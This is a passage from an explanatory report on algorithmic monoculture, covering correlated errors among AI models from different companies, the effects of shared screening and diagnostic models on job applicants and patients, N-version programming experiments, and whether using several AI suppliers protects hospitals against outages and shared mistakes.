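Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Switching from managers to the algorithm raises an employer's average from 1.241 to 1.279 if its rival uses managers, and from 1.228 to 1.237 if its rival uses the algorithm. Both therefore adopt the algorithm and average 1.237, slightly less than the 1.241 they would average if both used managers.

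This happens because the best candidate gets only one chance with the algorithm. When it ranks that person last, which it does 12.6% of the time, both employers pass over them. The managers are less accurate, but one employer's managers may spot someone the other's overlooked, so the best candidate goes without a job only 11.6% of the time. Using both methods produces the highest total because it combines the better ranking with an independent second look.

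The loss in this example is about 0.3%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, with a different pattern of errors, where the loss is about 4%. In an example with three employers, each gets an average of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under another common model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and occasional very large errors, an employer can even do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. The paper therefore shows that a better algorithm can lower the total, but not that it usually will.

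A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg), limits how large the damage can be. It proves that, for any number of employers and rankings, the best possible total value of the people hired is at most twice what employers achieve when each chooses for itself. The proof starts with the people employers would hire under the best arrangement. If other employers have already hired people who make up at least half of that value, the actual total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is in people who would still be available when the relevant employer's turn came. Employers could get this value by switching methods, so if they choose not to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

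A limit of two still allows the loss of half the possible value. The limit holds only if a ranking is more likely than not to put the better of any two candidates first. Systematic bias in the rankings raises the limit, and extreme bias removes it. The care-management algorithm would probably have failed this requirement, because it tended to score Black patients below white patients who were equally ill. In a related model, *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the loss from employers' self-interested choices disappears as the number of employers grows.

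### First choice or nothing

Applicants may have their own reasons to prefer a shared algorithm. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modeled a large job market in which applicants care which employer they get. Every applicant has a true value, and employers see a score equal to that value plus some error. An applicant's error is the same everywhere if employers share an algorithm, but is new at each employer if they evaluate separately. Employers make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level that exactly fills the available jobs.

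When employers share an algorithm, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one clears it at all of them and can take their favorite job. When employers evaluate applicants separately, an applicant may get an offer only from their ninth choice. The same number of people find jobs either way, so applicants do better on average with the shared algorithm.

Applicants face a bigger gamble when employers share an algorithm. A strong applicant who gets an unlucky score from it is rejected everywhere and gets no job. With separate evaluations, that applicant has many chances and needs only one good score. Some applicants are more likely to get their first choice under a shared algorithm but also more likely to get nothing, so which system they should prefer depends on how badly they need a job.

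Employers, however, do better with separate evaluations. With enough evaluations, they hire almost only the strongest applicants, even when each evaluation is much less accurate than the shared algorithm. Suppose Alice is a stronger applicant than Bob, but any single evaluation has a 25% chance of scoring Bob higher. As both collect more scores, the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's best shrinks toward zero. This result holds only if very large errors are rare. If they are common, a high score mostly reflects luck, and employers using separate evaluations can end up choosing almost at random.

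Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate evaluations would help as much in practice, because both models assume that evaluators' errors are independent. Managers at different companies tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and the companies' algorithms learn from overlapping data. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that employers could average their scores and share the result. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined ranking did best, separate rankings came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind.

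That is a good argument against assuming that shared decisions must be worse. However, someone would have to build and maintain all the separate models, which would remove much of the saving from sharing. And if every hospital got the combined answer from one supplier's computers, a single outage could still cut them all off.

### From job applicants to patients

Some medical decisions resemble hiring because they allocate something limited, such as donor organs, intensive-care beds or places in care-management programs. In these decisions, a shared algorithm mainly changes who misses out.

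Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to later research because its structure is different. Patients do not compete for a fixed number of places in diagnosis and most treatment, so if a shared model fails to detect a disease, every patient whose case it misses can go untreated at once.

Another of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments fits medicine better than hiring. Suppose two drugs treat the same disease, and hospitals always prescribe the one with the better results so far. If the better drug does badly in its first few patients by chance, a shared system may drop it, and nobody then collects the results that would correct the mistake. If hospitals learned from separate records, they would all drop the better drug only if they all had the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce evidence that identifies the better option.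 If one group had a 10% chance of settling on the worse drug, three separate groups starting from the same evidence would all do so only 0.1% of the time.

The risk is smaller in hiring because employers can't all hire the same person, so some have to try less obvious candidates. Hospitals, however, can all prescribe the same drug. Clinical trials reduce the risk by deliberately giving some patients each drug. With separate records, though, some hospitals may keep prescribing the worse drug until someone combines the results.

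Whether clinics should share a diagnostic model depends heavily on how many patients get a second opinion. Suppose separate models each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and one in ten of these patients also visits a clinic with a different model. If the models' mistakes are independent, both miss the disease in 1% of the patients who visit both clinics, and the overall miss rate is 9.1%. A shared model that repeats its mistakes at the second clinic is better overall if it misses the disease in fewer than 9.1% of patients who have it. That is only slightly below 10%, so a somewhat more accurate shared model is the better choice for most patients. But if every patient got a second opinion, the shared model would have to miss fewer than 1%.

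The calculation leaves out false alarms, which two different models would produce more often than one. It also treats all patients alike, although some can get another opinion much more easily than others. Peng and Garg found a similar inequality in their job market, where people who sent more applications had an advantage under separate evaluations but not under a shared algorithm. Patients with the money and time to travel would gain the most if clinics used different models.

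Institutions can often use different models without accepting less accurate ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. But a second model helps less if it tends to miss the same patients. If the correlation between the two models' misses were 0.3, they would both miss the disease in 3.7% of the patients they both checked, instead of 1% with no correlation. A shared model would then be the better choice only if it missed the disease in fewer than 3.7% of patients when everyone gets a second opinion, or fewer than 9.4% when only one in ten does.

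## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

On multiple-choice tests, AI models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. The reason is less clear, because any two test-takers tend to miss the hardest questions, even if they are very different.

Independently written programs can make the same mistakes, a problem software engineers encountered long before language models existed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if, as engineers had assumed, their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even programs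 with different designs tend to fail on the same ones.

### Counting shared wrong answers

Two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the error agreement rate, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

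The answers came from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which Stanford runs, each question has four options, three of them wrong, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would match a third of the time. Most questions on the other leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, have ten options, so random wrong picks would match much less often.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average error agreement rate | Pairs of models above chance |
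|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% | 100% |

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models had an error agreement rate of 97%, which is unsurprising because one is based on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. A hospital with one product built on each would have had two suppliers whose models made almost the same mistakes on this test.

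The team then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, the error agreement rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was about 13.5 points higher than an average pair's on HELM, and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face. Together, these characteristics explained between a third and three-fifths of the variation in agreement rates.

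The result for accuracy is the most worrying for hospitals, which would naturally choose among the best models, but it may have a fairly innocent explanation. As models improve, a growing share of the questions they still get wrong have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models can both give the correct answer and be counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth than others.

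Models can often choose the same wrong answer simply because it is tempting. Suppose that two models, whenever they get a question wrong, each pick the most tempting of the three wrong answers 75% of the time and split their other picks evenly between the remaining two. They would give the same answer to 59% of the questions they both got wrong, even if they had nothing else in common, which is almost exactly the HELM average.

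Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a different measure of similarity. It counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and then subtracts the agreement that the two models' accuracy would produce by itself:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two independent models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, both will be right 64% of the time and they will give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, their similarity is 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which distinguishes a confident mistake from a near tie. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.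 A weakness of both measures is that they don't account for some questions being harder than others.

Shared errors also cause trouble when one model grades another, a cheap and common way to test AI products. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A scribe company that used a second language model to check its notes could have the same problem.

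### Twenty employers choosing from the same applicants

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see how shared errors might affect people. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand for comparison. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were strongly correlated across models, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Judging a résumé is partly subjective, so some of these differences may not be mistakes.

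In one version of the simulation, 20 employers advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked people at random, each applicant would have a 75% chance of rejection at each employer, and only 0.3% would be rejected by all 20 (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all 20 employers used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

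Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more exclusion than random choice would. Random choice is a harsh standard, however, because some people are badly suited to a given job, and 20 careful human recruiters would also all reject them.

Exclusion was slightly higher when each employer used the newest model from one of the five companies than when employers picked at random from all 20 models. In another version of the simulation, each employer could fill only one job and applicants could choose among their offers. There, the newest models gave the best results. Employers using them hired more of the applicants whom the human raters had scored highly, so the models' accuracy helped more than the extra variety of a random mix. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared a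 single model.

When all employers used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Sending many applications also helped less. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find work if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

The newest models in this simulation date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. If errors become more alike as accuracy rises, current models may make the same mistakes even more often, but this is an extrapolation from older models.

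### Hard questions or similar models?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that measurements of monoculture depend heavily on what an analyst expects from independent models. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors, and Manish Raghavan helped write the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4% of them. But suppose neither model misses any of the easier half of the questions, and each misses 40% of the harder half. Even if their errors on the harder half are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of that half, which is 8% of the whole test. They share twice as many errors as their accuracy alone would suggest, only because some questions are harder than others.

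Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analyzing exams. It estimates

probability that model *j* is right on item *i* = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. The team treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer counts as a difficult item. They then subtracted these probabilities from the models' actual results and measured whether the differences were correlated across models. A positive correlation would mean that two models failed together more often than their ability and the difficulty of the items could explain.

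Applying this method to the same two leaderboards removed much of the apparent monoculture. On HELM, some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The correlations on Hugging Face also shrank, but a visible pattern remained.

That does not settle the matter for HELM, because nobody had measured the difficulty of the questions separately. The method infers difficulty from the models' answers, so a question counts as hard if many of the models got it wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard.

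Jo and colleagues showed this with models whose similarity they could control. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. When the team analyzed the random forests alone, the forests' errors seemed unrelated, although all 40 worked in much the same way. The analysis had labeled nearly every case as either very easy or very hard, and those labels accounted for the agreement. As the team added the other kinds of model, and then 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random, the difficulty estimates became less extreme and the correlation among the random forests appeared. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked independent when analyzed alone, but much less so when analyzed with other developers' models.

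Two explanations of the HELM result therefore remain. The models may be close to independent once question difficulty is accounted for, or they may all be so alike that the leaderboard has no dissimilar model to compare them with. Both would produce the same table of right and wrong answers, so a more elaborate analysis of that table cannot distinguish them. Jo and colleagues also prove that an analyst who keeps adding features to the baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Settling the question would take information from outside the table, such as answers from more varied models. Human answers might also help, since a question that people find easy but every model gets wrong would suggest a shared weakness.

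The Hugging Face data are more informative because the models come from a wider range of developers. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These clusters matched the models' origins, such as who had contributed them and which family they belonged to. They did not match overall accuracy or subjects, as they would have if one group had specialized in mathematics and the other in reading. The team concluded that there is some monoculture on this leaderboard.

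When two models both miss a rare disease, it goes untreated whatever the cause of the error, but the cause affects how a hospital can fix the problem. A model built differently could catch the disease if the first two missed it because they learned from the same flawed data, but a case that is hard for every reader probably needs more information, such as another blood test.

### Forecasts and medical cases

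Test questions are very different from practical decisions, but one study found that models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events listed on Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlations.

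Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlations between their errors are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who chose their numbers without regard for the question or each other would still have correlated errors. If half the events happened and each forecaster's numbers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation would be 0.86, higher than for any pair of models in the study. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but figures that low probably come from a different kind of forecast or calculation. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

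Another of Spiro's results does not have this flaw. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the error. All three models are out of date.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real medical cases from websites where doctors answer questions, scoring them against checklists based on the doctors' advice. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 39.2%. The paper also compared the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. On average, 24% of the cases that appeared on either of two models' lists appeared on both.

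This overlap is high if the concern is correlated failure. A value of 0.24 means that two models shared about 39 of their worst 100 cases, whereas two random lists of 100 would share about four. If one model did very badly on a patient's case, another was roughly ten times as likely as chance would suggest to do very badly on it too. Yan and colleagues call the overlap low, which it was for their purpose. They were testing whether the scores were low because the benchmark contained bad cases that no model could answer, in which case the lists would have been nearly the same.

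This comparison has the same ambiguity as the leaderboards, because some cases are harder than others and some checklists may be stricter. One model, GPT-4.1, did all the grading, so its mistakes could have put the same case on several lists. The scoring could also have understated the overlap. The lowest possible score is zero, and a weak model may have had more than 100 cases tied at zero, which would make its list partly arbitrary.

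The models also failed in similar ways. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe what went wrong in each model's worst cases. The most common fault in all six models was failing to use details about the patient, which accounted for 35% to 48% of these cases. For example, an answer might be correct for most people with the disease but dangerous for someone with this patient's other illnesses. Applying guidelines too rigidly accounted for another 22% to 32%. Although the models often failed on different patients, a reviewer could check any model's answers for these same two faults.

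### Do doctors and models miss the same patients?

Doctors are the usual safeguard for medical AI, and they differ from a language model more than another language model does. Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors make more mistakes when they are tired or have recently seen a similar case, while a model may invent facts, or change its answer when someone reorders the same information. This gives some reason to expect doctors and models to make mistakes on different patients. But models learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up the same bad habits of reasoning.

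Zöller and colleagues (2025), cited by Amoei and colleagues, gave 2,133 written cases to doctors and language models. Two models' errors were more alike than a doctor's and a model's. The differences between doctors and AI can be smaller in other tasks. In breast screening, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that AI also has difficulty with cancers that radiologists have trouble diagnosing.

Even if doctors and models make different mistakes when they work separately, they may make the same ones when they work together. Everett and colleagues (2026) examined 58 cases from a randomized trial and found that the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and 48% when it answered after the doctor. Models can also sway doctors. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), doctors who received wrong recommendations from a language model became 14 to 18 percentage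 points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training about AI. An AI scribe can influence the doctor in this way at every visit, since the doctor sees the model's draft before writing anything.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital test for shared errors before it adopts a model. Doctors would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and reviewers would compare both with a reference diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, reviewers check 1,000 cases:

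| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of these cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1. The model's accuracy alone would not show this overlap.

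The test makes sense, but few hospitals could do it well. Shared errors are rare, so 1,000 cases contain only about 15 of them. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of tests with 1,000 cases and 60% of tests with 20,000. Reviewers would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier made a major change to the model. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such a comparison from a hospital's own cases.

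### Four million job applications

Hiring, unlike medicine, has a large dataset of real decisions about the same people at different institutions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Because all the models came from one company, the study can show what happens to people when many employers use the same supplier, but not whether different companies' models make the same mistakes.

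Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Employers usually rejected applicants the model did not recommend. Of the 555 models, 42 screened applicants for more than one company, which matches the figure Bana gave in an interview.

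The models recommended rejecting 10% of people with four applications everywhere they applied, compared with 4% of people with ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these shares with what would be expected if each position kept its own rejection rate but decisions were independent across positions. This baseline is like having three different people, instead of one, each apply to one of three employers, and measuring how often all three are rejected.

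The observed share was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position had that rate and decided independently, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected everywhere, and about 0.02% of people with ten. These are rough estimates of the baseline, because some positions rejected many more people than others. The 4% of people with ten applications who were rejected everywhere is also only about 20 people out of 522.

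The researchers then looked for the same pattern in an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies used a mixture of people and software to choose whom to call back. Their rejections closely matched the baseline expected if each company had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the excess rejections at pymetrics come from having a single supplier.

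The comparison is less convincing because Kline's team designed the made-up applicants to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ, and someone who is poorly suited to one finance job will often be poorly suited to the next. Weak applicants therefore raise the same problem as hard questions. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well.

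Even very different models could reject the same person if they used the same data. Most of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. If an applicant played badly because of a headache, those results would count in every application they made through pymetrics during that time.

Quality matters less for the study's findings on race, because US guidelines compare the rates at which employers select each group. A rate below 80% of the highest group's can prompt an investigation if the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.6%) failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter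 of all applications from Black applicants.

Finally, the researchers asked whether anyone would have been rejected no matter where they applied. They had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 of the applicants, as if each person had applied everywhere. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to jobs that attracted similar applicants. They had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In the real data, 84% of people had applied for only one position.

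## Does using several suppliers protect against shared errors?

A hospital might buy a second AI product to take over when the first one stops working, or to check the first one's work for mistakes. An arrangement that does one of these jobs well can be useless for the other.

Suppose a hospital sends each recorded visit to its usual AI scribe and, if no draft comes back within two minutes, sends the recording to another company's scribe. This failover would keep the notes coming through most outages. But a draft that wrongly tells a patient to keep taking ibuprofen comes back on time, so the second scribe never gets the recording. To catch that mistake, the hospital would have to run both scribes on every visit and have someone settle the differences. Two scribes word almost every note differently, so a useful comparison has to pick out the few differences that could affect treatment.

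Both jobs also depend on what the two products share behind their brand names.

| What the two scribes share | If the cloud fails | If one company's application fails | If the model has learned a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and model | Both stop | The other can take over | Both are likely to repeat it |
| Cloud only | Both stop | The other can take over | The second model may catch it |
| Model only | The other can take over | The other can take over | Both are likely to repeat it |
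| Neither | The other can take over | The other can take over | The second model may catch it |

A hospital that kept Epic's AI Charting as a backup for Microsoft's Dragon Copilot would still rely on Azure for both. The table simplifies a little, because many cloud faults are partial. The Azure fault of March 2026 affected only one model, so a second product on the same cloud could have kept working. When Anthropic misrouted requests in 2025, customers who used the same version of Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. A mistake from Claude's training would have affected customers on all of these platforms.

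### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Using a second system to catch mistakes is an old idea in software. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Two versions can't form a majority, but if they disagree, at least one must be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that compared two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs near Gothenburg and switched its signals to red when they disagreed. In both systems, the safe fallback took effect only if the programs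 disagreed.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

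Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together in 127 cases, about a tenth as many.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes in geometry. The programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which can happen in two ways depending on which point is in the middle. More than one student overlooked the same possibility. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but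 not in the rounded arithmetic that the programs used.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

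Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misstating what they had done. The original paper concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. The experiment also covered only short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, that all solved the same problem.

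Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. It used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and had both failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

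Most of the overlap came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a geometry mistake, since the specification only required checking whether the points would fit.

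They then tried every possible group of three programs, with a majority vote on each case. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement is due to one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so the result is weaker evidence for using several suppliers than it first appears.

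Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three share a mistake, they outvote the one that is right. The worst groups failed 419 times, apparently because at least two members made the same mistake about the circle. A hospital with three AI models could have the same problem, and might trust the wrong answer more because two models agreed on it.

### Several models from the same data

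The programmers shared only a specification, but AI models can also share training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold study what a developer can achieve with several models trained on one dataset. The answer depends on why a model is wrong about a particular person.

Some errors come from chance in training. A developer may start training from random settings or show the model its examples in a random order, and either can change the model's answer about a borderline patient. Suppose that, with a given dataset, one training run in five gets this patient wrong. If the developer trains three models with fresh random choices, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Rerunning the training therefore makes a shared error of this kind unlikely, even though all three models learned from the same records.

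In other cases the dataset simply doesn't contain the information. If a share *p* of patients belongs to a rare subgroup, and the training data consist of *N* randomly chosen records, then

chance that the data contain nobody from the subgroup = (1 − p)^N

A random dataset of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including no one from a subgroup that makes up 1 in 1,000 people. If the subgroup is missing, a hundred models trained on those records may all fail the same patient. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the subgroup falls to 0.7%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more records. Even when the subgroup is included, one record may not be enough for a model to learn from.

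The paper proves a more general version of this limit. In the worst case, the developer needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance that every model fails a person to γ, for small γ, however the models are trained. The paper warns that running several models provides "false security" in such cases unless the models have independent data.

The same arithmetic also gives a reason to share a model. Suppose five suppliers each have 1,000 records from different patients. Each supplier's dataset has a 37% chance of lacking the rare subgroup. If the suppliers pooled their records, a model trained on all 5,000 would lack the subgroup only if all five datasets did, and the chance of that is only 0.7%. A patient who visits only one clinic would be much better off with the pooled model.

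The paper's positive result uses a property called replicability. A training method is replicable if, with the same random choices, it usually gives the same answer about a person even when it learns from a different sample of data. This sounds like a recipe for monoculture, but it means that mistakes come mainly from the random choices, which a developer can change. If *q* is the chance that one run gets a person wrong (and is below one half), and *ρ* is the chance that two samples lead to different answers, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets

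chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But replicable training can need far more data. For a small number of models, according to the paper, it is usually more efficient to train each on its own part of a larger dataset.

A shared foundation model can undo the benefit of using several suppliers. Suppose a foundation model has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for some kind of patient, and every product built on a model with that blind spot gets those patients wrong. Two products built on the same model have a 10% chance of both failing those patients. If the products used separate models with independent blind spots, the chance would be 1%. Real models are less independent than in this example, judging by how often they choose the same wrong answers on tests.

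These theorems concern models that answer yes-or-no questions with known correct answers. A scribe's note is much more complicated, so the figures don't carry over to it. The distinction still applies, because having the same scribe write a note three times can expose a random slip but not an error in a drug name it never learned.

### What insurers say about suppliers

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether suppliers are really separate. They can pay for one customer's loss because most other customers aren't claiming at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that when a widely used foundation model fails, many customers claim at once. Its survey of 26 insurance products found none that publicly offered to cover the combined losses across insurers' clients. The survey used marketing material and public filings, so actual contracts may differ.

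Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, raises the same concern about the models that insurers themselves use. If two commercial services depend on the same foundation model, buying both does not diversify the risk from that model. Blier-Wong recommends a fallback that avoids the shared component, such as an older type of statistical model that uses only structured data. The hospital equivalent might be a fixed rule that checks for dangerous drug combinations without using a language model.

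*The Insurability Frontier* assumes that every customer of a failed model would suffer at once, which is probably too pessimistic. Blier-Wong points out that companies adapt a shared model differently and use it for different purposes, so the same error can have different consequences.

The evidence on outages is more encouraging. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most developers of AI applications keep "hot backups", live connections to another model provider that can take over immediately, but it gives no figures to support this. If this is true, one provider's failure would stop far fewer products than its market share suggests. This is compatible with Blier-Wong's argument, since a backup can protect a product from an outage without correcting any of the product's mistakes.

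Two suppliers can easily depend on the same model or cloud provider by accident. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies hold about 80% of the market for foundation models and three clouds provide about 60% of the computing. If two scribe companies each chose a model provider at random, weighted by market share, they would choose the same one at least 21% of the time. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its second supplier is independent of its first.

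Backups may also fail if everyone needs them at once. Suppose three providers each handle a third of all requests and one goes down. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each would suddenly get 50% more traffic. Trout and colleagues note that current failover arrangements mainly help individual organizations manage their own load, and that model providers have yet to prove they are as resilient as the large cloud providers. They suggest shared rules for spreading redirected requests among providers, so that one failure does not overload the next service.

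Another way to use several suppliers is for different hospitals to choose different ones. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) proposes something similar for insurers. It models a cloud failure that hits a large share of an insurer's customers, then examines how the insurer's total exposure is spread across cloud providers, instead of asking each customer to use several. In a region with twenty hospitals, ten could use one scribe and ten another. No hospital would have a backup scribe, but one supplier's failure would affect only ten hospitals. Someone would have to coordinate this, because otherwise the hospitals might all pick the market leader.

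### The costs of a mixed system

A second system brings new ways to fail, particularly if it must exchange data with the first. Adams and colleagues, in a study included in the review *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality* (Li, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), found that 209 of 2,625 US safety reports about health software (7.9%) involved problems between a record system and other software. Medication was the largest category, followed by laboratory tests and radiology. In 111 of the 209 events, the problem reached the patient but caused no direct harm.

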